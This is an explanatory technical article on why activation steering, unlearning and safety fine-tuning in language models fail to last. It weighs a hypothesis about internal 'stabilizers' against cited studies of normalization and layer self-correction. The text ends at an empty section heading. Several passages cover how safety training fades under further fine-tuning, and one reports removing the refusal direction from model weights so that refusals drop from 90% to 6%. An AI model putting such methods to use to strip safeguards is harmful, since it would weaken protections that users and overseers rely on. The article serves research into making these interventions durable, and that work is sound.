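# Internal stabilizing mechanisms and the durability of steering, unlearning and safety fine-tuning in language models

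## How a language model carries information, and three ways to change its behaviour

Developers can change a large language model's behaviour after its main training. They can add a vector to the model's internal state while it runs (activation steering), train it to lose particular knowledge (unlearning), or train it to refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave safely (safety fine-tuning). None of these changes reliably lasts. Beyond some point, strengthening a steering vector stops increasing the wanted behaviour and starts to ruin the text. Unlearned knowledge can come back after a little further training, sometimes on data that does not contain it. Safety fine-tuning can fade when someone trains the model further for an unrelated, harmless purpose.

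One proposed explanation for all of this is that a language model contains parts that limit how far a change to its internal state spreads. To judge that explanation, readers need some knowledge of what the internal state is and how it moves through the model.

### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 forward passes.

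Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 96). The model first looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

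Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For each token, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. The stream does no computing of its own. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that this happens. Some neurons have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they would erase the pattern that activates them. The researchers guessed that models do this to free up space in the stream, which is limited. A vector added from outside reaches the last layer by default, but the model may contain mechanisms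 that remove it.

### What a layer does

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) then works on each token separately.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For a given token, each head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. A function called softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average value vectors, which are linear transformations of the activations at those positions. It then applies one more linear transformation and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "the bridge was closed because it", a head at "it" might put most of its weight on "bridge" and so bring over information about the bridge. The weights must sum to one even when no earlier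 token is useful. In that case, a large share often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

The MLP has no access to other positions. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically 4d of them, sets the negative ones to zero (or applies some smoother version of that rule), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to length d. In symbols:

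MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of learned constants. Zeroing the negative values keeps the block from reducing to a single linear map and lets the output change sharply for some changes of input and hardly at all for others.

Put together, one layer performs two updates on the stream h, where the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the left:

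h ← h + attention(norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

### Normalization

The function norm in those updates is a normalization layer, which rescales an activation to a fixed size before attention or the MLP reads it. Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three widely used families of models with downloadable weights, all use a version named RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it. It divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them:

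RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

The vector g holds one learned multiplier per coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. (Real implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

A toy activation with two coordinates, (3, 4), has a root mean square of √12.5, or about 3.54, so with both multipliers at 1 the output is roughly (0.85, 1.13). The activation (30, 40) gives the same output, because multiplying an activation by any positive number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, and the two cancel. The output therefore depends only on the activation's direction.

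LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and usually adds a learned shift. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. In their experiments on translation and several other tasks, RMSNorm did about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. The two rescale identically when the coordinates already average zero. The difference matters little for the durability of steering, since both discard the activation's overall length.

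The position of the normalization layer matters more. The original transformer normalized the stream itself after every addition. Modern models normalize only the copy that goes into attention or the MLP. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says they do this because it makes training more stable. The stream itself therefore keeps its size and can grow from layer to layer, and a vector added from outside stays in it at full size. But the input to attention and the MLP has a fixed size, so normalization is a possible cause when stronger steering stops helping.

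Some frontier models no longer use a single stream with plain addition. In an ordinary transformer, every earlier output enters the sum with a weight of 1. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses attention residuals (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*), which replace those fixed weights with learned ones (Raschka, *Attention Residuals*). DeepSeek V4 instead carries several streams side by side and mixes them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most tools for studying the inside of a model assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to designs with several. The steering experiments below all use models with a single stream and plain addition.

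### Steering: changing the activations

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) shortened the reasoning that models write out before a final answer. One of their examples is a school exercise, adding three quadratic polynomials. The long solution takes 603 tokens, including a recheck of the arithmetic at the end, and a concise one takes 251.

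They collected 50 questions, each with a long solution from the model itself and a short one from GPT-4o. They fed each question and solution through the model and recorded the activation at the last token, at one chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation on short solutions) − (mean activation on long solutions)

Whatever the short and long solutions have in common, such as the subject matter, should largely cancel in the subtraction. What remains is, with luck, a direction that stands for brevity. That hope rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. While the model writes a new answer, the developer adds the vector at the same layer for every new token:

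h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Steering changes none of the model's weights, so once the developer stops adding v, the next answer comes from the original model.

Azizi and colleagues used this method to cut the length of reasoning by up to 67% without losing accuracy. The 67% cut was for an 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote 46% less on the same problems and 51% less on a harder set.

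Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, tried the same idea and got a much smaller effect. They built a vector from matched terse and verbose texts for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested it at a range of strengths. The vector points towards verbosity, so a negative α shortens the output. The table shows how much they could shorten each model's output before it collapsed.

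| Model | Mean length of the activation at the steered layer | α at the most shortening | Shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 | about 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 | about 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −25 | about 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −160 | about 12% |

Beyond these strengths, steering towards shorter answers made the models end their text at once and produce nothing. Steering towards longer answers had a more gradual effect, as Qwen's median answer rose smoothly from 203 tokens to 258 before stronger steering led to text that ran on without stopping. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, the study's main subject, changed none of this.

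The table also shows that a value of α means little unless we know the length of the activation. The vector in these experiments has length 1, so α is the length of the push. In Llama, a push of 6 is almost two thirds as long as the activation, while in Qwen, a push of 25 is less than a tenth as long.

The two studies do not really contradict each other. Azizi and colleagues worked with models trained to reason at length, which tend to go back over earlier steps and check them, so there was probably more padding to remove. They also set α with a formula that limits how far the model's output probabilities may move, rather than looking for the point of collapse as Bhandari and Wade did. Bhandari and Wade measured length on only about ten prompts at each strength, so their percentages are rough. Other behaviours are no easier to steer. Earlier work reviewed in *Understanding (Un)Reliability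 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering effects differ a great deal between behaviours and are often unreliable or even the opposite of what was intended.

Steering vectors can come from a sparse autoencoder as well as from a difference of means. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as weighted sums of directions, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of the weights at zero for any one token. Each direction is called a feature, and many features match a recognisable idea. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

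Adding a feature's direction to the stream steers the model towards the idea the feature represents. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used this to distract models, for instance by boosting a feature for cooking terms while asking how to organise a closet.

### Unlearning and safety fine-tuning: changing the weights

The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, whereas the model computes new activations in every forward pass. Unlearning and safety fine-tuning change the weights.

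Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A training program compares the model's output with the output the developer wants, works out which direction to change each weight to narrow the gap, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. To get shorter answers, the developer would train the model on questions paired with short answers. The model would then answer briefly without an added vector, because its weights have changed.

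Safety fine-tuning uses the same method with different examples. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for answers that human or automated raters judge to be safe. In either case, the change is meant to last as long as the weights do.

Unlearning starts from a forget set, the data whose content the developer wants to remove, such as a copyrighted book or technical detail that would help someone make a weapon. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at producing that content, and usually includes ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. For the example of shorter answers, the forget set could be long-winded solutions, with training that makes each of them less probable, although unlearning normally targets knowledge rather than style. One difficulty is that a model that has stopped writing long solutions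 can very likely still write them, and a model that no longer recites a fact may still hold it in its weights.

The methods also differ in where they make the change, and so in how it can be lost. A steering vector can lose its effect within a single forward pass, as later layers respond to it, or over the course of an answer, as the model processes the text it has already generated. A change to the weights persists across passes and answers until someone trains the model again. A part of the model that shrinks an added vector within one pass therefore doesn't change any weights. To use such parts to explain why safety training fades or unlearned knowledge returns, one would have to show separately that they affect what further training does to the weights.

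## What the hypothesis claims and what would count as evidence

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, proposed that later layers correct a steered activation until it again resembles the activations that ordinary text produces. That would make a model's behaviour hard to steer. A broader version of the idea covers unlearning and safety fine-tuning too. Call any part or learned behaviour of a model a stabilizer if it reduces the later effect of a change to the model's activations. The broad hypothesis is that stabilizers explain why all three kinds of intervention fail to last, and it rests on four premises:

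1. The model has a stabilizer.
2. The stabilizer damps the change that this particular intervention makes, and not only random changes.
3. The damping is large enough to account for the failure.
4. For changes to the weights, the stabilizer also pushes behaviour back towards the original during later training.

Premises 1 to 3 would be enough to explain failed steering, but experiments that only run a finished model cannot establish premise 4.

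### Having a stabilizer is not enough

Premise 1 is the easiest to support. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Mistral, a layer's contribution tended to partly oppose that of the layer just before it. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the next layer was reacting to the change.

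The correction was selective, though. If a push Δ along some direction makes the next layer add λΔ, the push becomes (1 + λ)Δ. Among the strongest directions in a corrected layer's output, λ clustered around −1, which cancels the push completely, and around 0.5, which makes it 50% larger. A steering vector could lie mostly in cancelled directions, mostly in strengthened ones, or in neither, and the only way to find out is to take measurements on that vector.

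Random noise is a poor substitute for that measurement, because a model can dampen noise well and still respond to a steering vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations at an early layer towards different directions and recorded how far the activations near the end of the model moved. They built some directions from matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", much as developers build steering vectors. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for gender and wealth moved the late activations more than random directions did. Across six models, an even mixture of two directions built from matched sentences needed a larger change to have the same effect as either direction alone, after the researchers adjusted for the model's sensitivity to each. Mixtures of random directions showed no such difference.

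Showing that a change shrinks from layer to layer is not enough evidence for Premise 3. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examined five models that got problems wrong because of typos and similar errors in the prompt. For each layer, it measured how far the errors moved the activations, whether putting back the clean activations restored the right answer, and whether a small trained add-on could make up for the damage. These measures peaked at different layers, so the layer where a change grows or shrinks most need not be the one that determines whether the model fails.

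### Ceiling, damping and restoring pull

An intervention's effect hits a ceiling, or saturates, when more strength adds nothing, for example when answers are 30% shorter at both α = 4 and α = 8. Damping means that the change shrinks as it passes through later layers. A restoring pull moves the model back towards its old state and would continue until none of the change was left.

Damping reduces how far a push moves something, as honey does to a spoon, but the spoon stays where it stops. A restoring pull moves the object back toward where it started, as a stretched spring does when released.

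Damping can reduce the effect of every push without limiting how large that effect can get. If later layers pass on half of every push, then a push of 20 does what a push of 10 would have done without damping. Some damping also weakens as the push grows. Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposing response began to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's contribution. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports something similar in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing one token after another. Later layers corrected most of a push made at layer 6, but pushes towards extreme values left a lasting difference.

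With this sort of damping, steering would work only when it is strong. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering sometimes requires setting a feature to up to ten times its normal maximum, although they did not test this with steering vectors. Even if they are right, damping would not explain why extra strength stops helping. Normalization is a better candidate for that.

A measure of the wanted behaviour can level off because the effect has reached a ceiling or because the text has degenerated, so an experiment also has to track text quality. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) sets the limit of useful strength at the point where the model clearly degenerates, for instance by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens or by giving the same output whatever the prompt.

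### Measuring damping

Relative damping compares the length of a change with the length of the activation around it, at an early layer and at a later one:

relative damping = (‖Δ later‖ / ‖h later‖) ÷ (‖Δ early‖ / ‖h early‖)

Here h is the activation without the intervention, Δ is the change the intervention makes to it, and the double bars mean length. A value of 1 means the change has grown or shrunk in proportion to the stream. Lower values mean damping, and values above 1 mean later layers have amplified the change.

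Suppose steering shifts an activation of length 100 by 10. Twenty layers later, the shift has grown to 12 and the activation to 240. The shift has fallen from 10% of the activation's length to 5%, so the relative damping is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. Because of normalization, the shift's relative size matters more than its absolute size for what happens in later layers. Activations normally grow with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly from layer to layer.

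In this example the later layers need not have cancelled anything. They may only have diluted the shift by adding other material. To tell cancellation from dilution, one can measure how much of the change still lies along the original vector v:

projection = (Δ later · v) / ‖v‖

Dilution does not change this projection, however large the stream becomes. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the projection fell roughly exponentially over the following layers, which suggests cancellation. They also found that the perturbed stream turned back towards its normal direction, but dilution could also have caused this.

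A change can have an effect even if it is later cancelled. In another experiment, Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. With early-layer injections, it answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The change had evidently affected later layers and, through them, the output. A low value for damping or projection therefore doesn't prove that an intervention has failed, so behaviour has to be measured separately.

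### Three timescales

A change can fade within a forward pass, over an answer, or through further training.

| Timescale | What carries the change forward | How its effect fades |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Activations, from layer to layer | Later layers damp the change |
| One answer | The text so far and the activations computed for it | The original behaviour returns while the developer is still steering (recovery) |
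| Further training | The weights, from one training step to the next | Training removes the effect (reversal) or brings back unlearned knowledge (relearning) |

Evidence about one timescale does not necessarily apply to another. For example, damping within a forward pass does not by itself build up over an answer, because the developer adds the steering vector at full strength for every new token.

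Later layers may dampen a change made earlier in a forward pass, but this does not explain why a fine-tuned behaviour would fade under further training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model's final output is right, so it already compensates for whatever later layers do to the change. If those layers still weakened the new behaviour, they would do so from the first answer, not only months later when someone trains the model on something else.

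### Why resistance to change does not explain reversal

Suppose a stabilizer makes a model equally hard to change in every direction. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests would take more training, but the refusals would also be harder to remove by later training it on something like cooking recipes. Safety training would therefore last, whereas the hypothesis has to explain why it doesn't.

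Reversal needs something that favours the old state over the new one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the amount of training data does this. In their mathematical model, a small amount of further training disturbs the fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The safety data is far smaller than the original training text, so the language model loses its fit to the safety data much faster. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

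Researchers tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier version than forward toward a later one. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training backward gave the lower error in every case. For Llama2-7B on a set of general instructions, the error was 0.159 going back one version and 0.202 going forward. The comparison is imperfect because the two directions use different answers, and the earlier version's answers may simply be easier to predict.

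Even if Ji and colleagues are right, the asymmetry comes from the data, not from a component that acts during a forward pass. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes their theory in terms of a "restoring force", which makes it sound like an internal stabilizer. A defender of premise 4 would still have to show that normalization, attention sinks or compensating layers produce such a force.

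### Three hard cases

A model that halved every change to its activations would have a stabilizer, but a developer could double α to restore the full effect. The damage to the text would change in proportion to the wanted behaviour, so steering would work as well as it would without the stabilizer. Such a model would meet premises 1 and 2 but fail premise 3. A stabilizer can explain failed steering only if it shrinks the wanted effect more than the damage, or keeps the wanted effect below a ceiling.

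Suppose a model has two copies of a circuit, meaning a group of components that together do one job. Both copies recall the same fact, and unlearning disables one of them. If the second copy was already active and its output stays the same, the fact survives because the developer disabled only one copy. Nothing has reduced the change that the developer made, so the second copy is not a stabilizer. If the second copy's output rises after the first is disabled, it is compensating and counts as a stabilizer. Measuring the second copy's output before and after unlearning would show which of these happened.

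Researchers do not always separate compensation from redundancy. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that models tolerate interventions on whole layers partly because they contain many parallel paths, and it cites compensation by later components as support. But parallel paths could produce the same robustness without any component reacting to the intervention.

Finally, a model may drift off topic under steering, reread what it has written, and return to the question. McKenzie and colleagues observed this in 3.8% of the steered answers of Llama-3.3-70B. The model could recover in this way even if relative damping were exactly 1 in every forward pass. This behaviour counts as a stabilizer because the definition includes learned behaviour. It is a restoring pull because the user's question stays in the context as a fixed point to return to. But it acts over the course of an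 answer, so it cannot explain why steering fails on the first token, and it changes no weights.

### Rival explanations

Each of these failures also has explanations that need no stabilizer:

- a poor steering direction, which does not represent the wanted behaviour well
- spare pathways, which produce the old behaviour without passing through the part that the developer changed
- a shallow weight change, which alters what the model usually does but leaves the old ability almost intact
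- pressure from training data, when later examples reward the old behaviour

A poor direction is hard to rule out in advance. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well a vector steers and how widely it separates examples with and without the behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits in one model and found that they responded differently to increasing strength. Autonomy and deference rose with strength until a sudden collapse, while for persistence and risk calibration more strength only made the model worse. The length of the vector did not predict the pattern, so a stabilizer that responds only to the size of the intervention cannot fully explain these results.

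A good steering direction can also fail if it is applied at the wrong strength. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, first with the best fixed strength and then with a strength chosen separately for each token. On text outside the tuning set, the share of next tokens that were not Chinese fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. This modest gain shows that some apparent resistance comes from steering too strongly or too weakly.

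In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment so far on changes to weights. They built steering into the weights of five models by weakening or removing the refusal direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on general example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%.

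On average, training restored only about 1% of the missing direction to the weights, so the models had regained most of the behaviour by some means other than undoing the edit. A separate run used a reward for good answers, so it contained no written refusals to copy, and the refusal rate stayed at 7%.

These results fit spare pathways and pressure from training data better than a pull on the edited weights. They do not exclude a stabilizer elsewhere in the model, because Glass and colleagues did not trace the route. They also did not vary the share of refusals while keeping the rest of the training the same, which would test data pressure directly. Data pressure is a poor fit for one result: in SOLAR-10.7B, ordinary fine-tuning completely removed the effect of steering towards brief answers, although few of the examples directly contradicted it.

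"Shallow change" and "spare pathway" can describe the same thing, because a change that leaves an ability intact also leaves routes to it. Of the three explanations, only a stabilizer requires the model to react to the intervention.

### The decisive test

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to weaken the stabilizer, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the intervention works better or lasts longer.

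For steering, a fair test compares the best result at any strength with the stabilizer to the best result at any strength without it, at the same quality of text. If the two are equal, the stabilizer was not what limited steering. A larger effect at the same α without the stabilizer is not sufficient evidence, because it would also appear in a model whose stabilizer halves every change, where the developer could get the same effect by doubling α.

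The tools for such a test exist for at least one stabilizer, layer normalization. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalization layers from OpenAI's GPT-2 models and fine-tuned the models until they worked without them. Because the fine-tuning also changes the weights, the right control is a GPT-2 with the same extra training and its normalization layers still in place. GPT-2 also suits this test because it is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighbouring layers. However, GPT-2 is old and small, so a result from it might not hold for current models.

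McKenzie and colleagues came close to running the decisive test for recovery during an answer. They set 26 features linked to self-correction to zero while steering Llama-3.3-70B. The share of answers in which the model successfully corrected itself fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not reduce its attempts to correct itself. The features contribute to recovery, but removing them prevented only about one successful correction per hundred answers.

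A test for safety fine-tuning would compare two copies of a model that refuse equally often, one of which has a weakened stabilizer. The experimenter would give both the same further training and count the steps until the refusals disappeared. If premise 4 is right, the refusals should last longer in the copy with the weakened stabilizer. If the stabilizer merely resists all change, they should disappear sooner in that copy, because a weaker stabilizer would protect them less. If they disappear at the same rate in both, something other than the stabilizer causes the loss, such as the training data or pathways that the safety training never touched.

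## Normalization and the ceiling on steering strength

Attention and the MLP only receive activations that a normalization layer has rescaled to a fixed size. A steering vector can make up at most all of a rescaled activation, and as its share grows, everything else in the activation shrinks. This puts a ceiling on steering strength, which can be calculated with Pythagoras' theorem.

### The arithmetic of the ceiling

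Take an activation h of length 100 and a steering vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to it. After the developer adds αv, the activation has length √(100² + α²). To keep the numbers simple, suppose that normalization rescales it to length 1. (RMSNorm rescales it to length √d and then applies its learned multipliers.) The normalized activation has two components:

along v: α / √(100² + α²)

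along the original h: 100 / √(100² + α²)

| α | Component along v | Component along the original h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1000 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 2000 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

At low strengths, doubling α nearly doubles the component along v, but doubling it from 1000 to 2000 adds less than 0.004. That increase still does damage, because it halves what is left of the original activation, which holds the information about the prompt. A stabilizer that only halved every change would not limit the component along v in this way.

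The component also depends on what later layers write to the stream. Suppose the developer adds v at strength 100, and later layers then add enough other material that the rest of the stream grows to 400. The vector keeps its full length of 100, so it has been diluted rather than cancelled, but its normalized component is now 100 / √(400² + 100²), or 0.24. To get back to 0.71 at that depth, the developer would have needed a strength of 400.

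### Why the stream grows

Growth on this scale is normal. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the length of an activation increases by about 4.5% per layer over most of the model's depth, so it quadruples in about 32 layers. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth by several orders of magnitude between the input and the last layers of current models.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, trace the growth to layers only adding to the stream. An update that points the same way as the stream makes it longer, and so does a perpendicular one. For example, adding a perpendicular update of length 30 to a stream of length 100 gives a length of 104.4. Only updates that point against the stream can shorten it, and a long run of those is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions unless the model learns to produce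 them.

Because each block normalizes its input, it writes the same update to a stream of length 100 as to one of length 400 that points the same way. An update of length 30 turns the shorter stream by about 17 degrees and the longer one by about 4, so the same update has less effect as the stream grows. Late layers could write longer updates to compensate, but that requires larger weights, which training usually penalizes. Figliolia and Millidge built an alternative design that scales each update to the current length of the stream. In their comparisons, the streams of standard models became up to 120 times longer than those of the alternative.

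A steering vector is another update to the residual stream, so the same arithmetic applies to it. Unlike a layer, a developer can measure the activation's norm before choosing the steering strength.

Srivastava and Kanan do not regard the growth as a defect. In 16 models, they found that the learned multipliers of the normalization layers (the vector g in the RMSNorm formula) grow and change direction with depth, which they interpret as a code for the layer's position. They then designed a model with this code built in. Its residual stream ended up with 4 to 100 times the variance of the ordinary design's, and it reached the same loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computing power.

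Increasing the multipliers together does not raise the ceiling on steering, because it scales the steered part of the activation and the rest by the same factor. A stream with 100 times the variance, however, is about ten times as long, so a steering vector of fixed size makes up a smaller share of it. If developers adopt designs with such high variance, a fixed vector added at an early layer will probably have even less effect in later layers.

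### What theory predicts as strength increases

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau worked out how a model's output changes with α. Three of their results concern a simplified model with no layers or normalization. It stores one vector h for each context and multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, that each concept is a separate set of tokens, and that each context contains tokens from only one concept.

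In this model, adding αv changes a token's score by αM. M is the token's log-odds, a fixed number that measures how much more probable the token is after text that shows the concept than after text that doesn't. The token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(αM).

Suppose a developer steers a model towards joy. The next token is "happy" (M = 2) with probability 8%, "ecstatic" (M = 3) with probability 1%, or one of the other tokens (all M = 0) with probability 91%.

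| α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 35% | 12% | 47% |
| 2 | 47% | 43% | 90% |
| 3 | 28% | 71% | 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The probability of "happy" rises, peaks near α = 1.7 and then falls, because "ecstatic" has a higher M and takes probability from it. By the first theorem, almost every token follows such a curve, and tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than those inside it. Only the target tokens with the highest M keep rising. By the second theorem, the probability of the whole concept, shown in the last column, rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off without falling.

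The third theorem is about loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Near α = 0 the loss increases with the square of α:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × (average variance of M) × α²

The variance is over possible next tokens, and the average is over contexts. In the example, the loss rises by about 0.002 at α = 0.1 and by about 0.008 at α = 0.2, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. Steering at any strength raises the loss on text like the training data, although weak steering raises it very little. A developer who wants the model to depart from that text may be happy to accept the higher loss.

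The fourth result is for real transformers, with their normalization layers. When a developer steers at some layer, the stream at the end of the model is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that later layers write differently because of the push. Each of those layers reads an input of fixed size, so there is a limit to how large its output can get, and R(α) stays below some maximum however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit. Once it is far longer than the other two, the final normalization layer returns little else, and the scores approach

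LN(±v)Wᵀ

LN is the normalization layer, W is now the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores, and the sign matches that of α. The expression does not depend on the prompt, so a model steered this hard produces the same probabilities whatever the user asked.

Any stabilizer in the later layers may write an update that opposes v, but by the same argument that update has a maximum length, so strong enough steering always exceeds it. The weakening opposition that Patrawala and colleagues measured fits this.

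### Which predictions need normalization

The S-shaped curve appears even in a model without normalization, where it levels off because a probability cannot exceed 100%. So if a behaviour stops increasing with α, that alone is not evidence that normalization is the cause.

The loss at very high strengths is more informative. In the simplified model, the scores keep moving apart as α grows, so the loss increases without limit, eventually in proportion to α. In a transformer, the scores approach fixed values, so the loss should plateau.

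*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* tested these predictions on eleven language models, with between a few million and several billion parameters. For each of twelve traits and topics, such as joy, evil and medicine, the researchers built a vector from 500 passages that showed the concept and 500 comparison passages. They generated 32 answers to each of twelve prompts at every steering strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the presence of the concept. They also measured the loss on a million tokens of web text.

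The loss curved upwards from zero in all the models and flattened at high strengths, as the transformer result predicts. As strength increased, the probabilities of most of the top tokens rose and then fell, while a few tokens came to hold most of the probability. At α = 200 the most probable tokens after steering towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The curves for whole concepts were mostly S-shaped. In the exceptions, a punctuation mark sometimes became the most probable token and the text degenerated before the concept's curve had levelled off. The simplified model also predicted poorly which tokens would dominate. The dominant tokens generally had the most extreme log-odds only when the researchers steered the final layer, where no later layers could change the result.

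The tests support a ceiling for very strong steering, but they don't show that developers usually reach it. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments on shortening answers, the largest usable push was 0.64 times the length of the activation in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma, 0.38 in Mistral and 0.09 in Qwen. If the vector was roughly perpendicular to the activation, the normalized activation's component along v was between 0.09 and 0.54 at these limits. In that case, all four models collapsed while this component was still increasing almost in proportion to α and at least 84% of the original component was left.

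So something other than a full ceiling stopped steering there. It may have been the steering itself, since a strong enough push towards shorter answers makes the end-of-text token the most probable next token. Or the push may have produced activations unlike any the later layers received in training, which can garble their output well before the prompt stops affecting it.

### A normalization layer that weakened trained vectors

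In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a particular normalization layer interfering with steering. They trained their steering vectors instead of computing them from examples, rewarding the model for correct answers to maths problems and adjusting only the vector. Each training run placed one vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer model for mathematics.

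Without a vector, the model averaged 14.3 points on six maths benchmarks. A vector at almost any layer raised this to between 35 and 40. A vector at layer 23 or 24 raised it to only about 21, compared with 35.5 at layer 22 and 38.2 at layer 25.

To find the cause, the researchers trained more vectors at each step between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance largely recovered when the vector was placed just after the normalization layer at the start of layer 25. They concluded that passing through this normalization layer limits the vector's effect.

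The experiment shows where the loss occurred but doesn't fully explain how, because adding the vector after the normalization layer changes several things at once. The vector avoids both the division by the activation's length and the learned multipliers, which could be small in the coordinates that matter for its effect. It also reaches only the attention block of layer 25, so it can be as large as that block requires without displacing anything in the residual stream. A vector added before normalization reaches every later block and the final output, and making it longer crowds out other information for all of them.

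This does not look like a general rule either. Vectors at layers 0 to 22 also had to pass through layer 25's normalization layer, and they worked. Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the study, showed no similar drop from one layer to the next until its last layer. The gap in Qwen also narrowed when the model always chose its most probable token instead of sampling. Layers 23 and 24 then scored 31.4 and 33.4, compared with 37.1 and 40.8 for their neighbours.

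The early vectors probably worked because the layers just after them responded before the vectors were diluted. Sinii and colleagues tracked the change that each vector caused as it moved through the model. The change soon became almost perpendicular to the vector trained for the later layer, so the early vector was not simply reaching that layer and having the same effect as the later vector. Dilution alone therefore doesn't show that a vector had little effect. A vector that counts for only 0.24 late in the model may have had its main effect twenty layers earlier, when it counted for 0.71.

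### A depth limit for sparse autoencoder features

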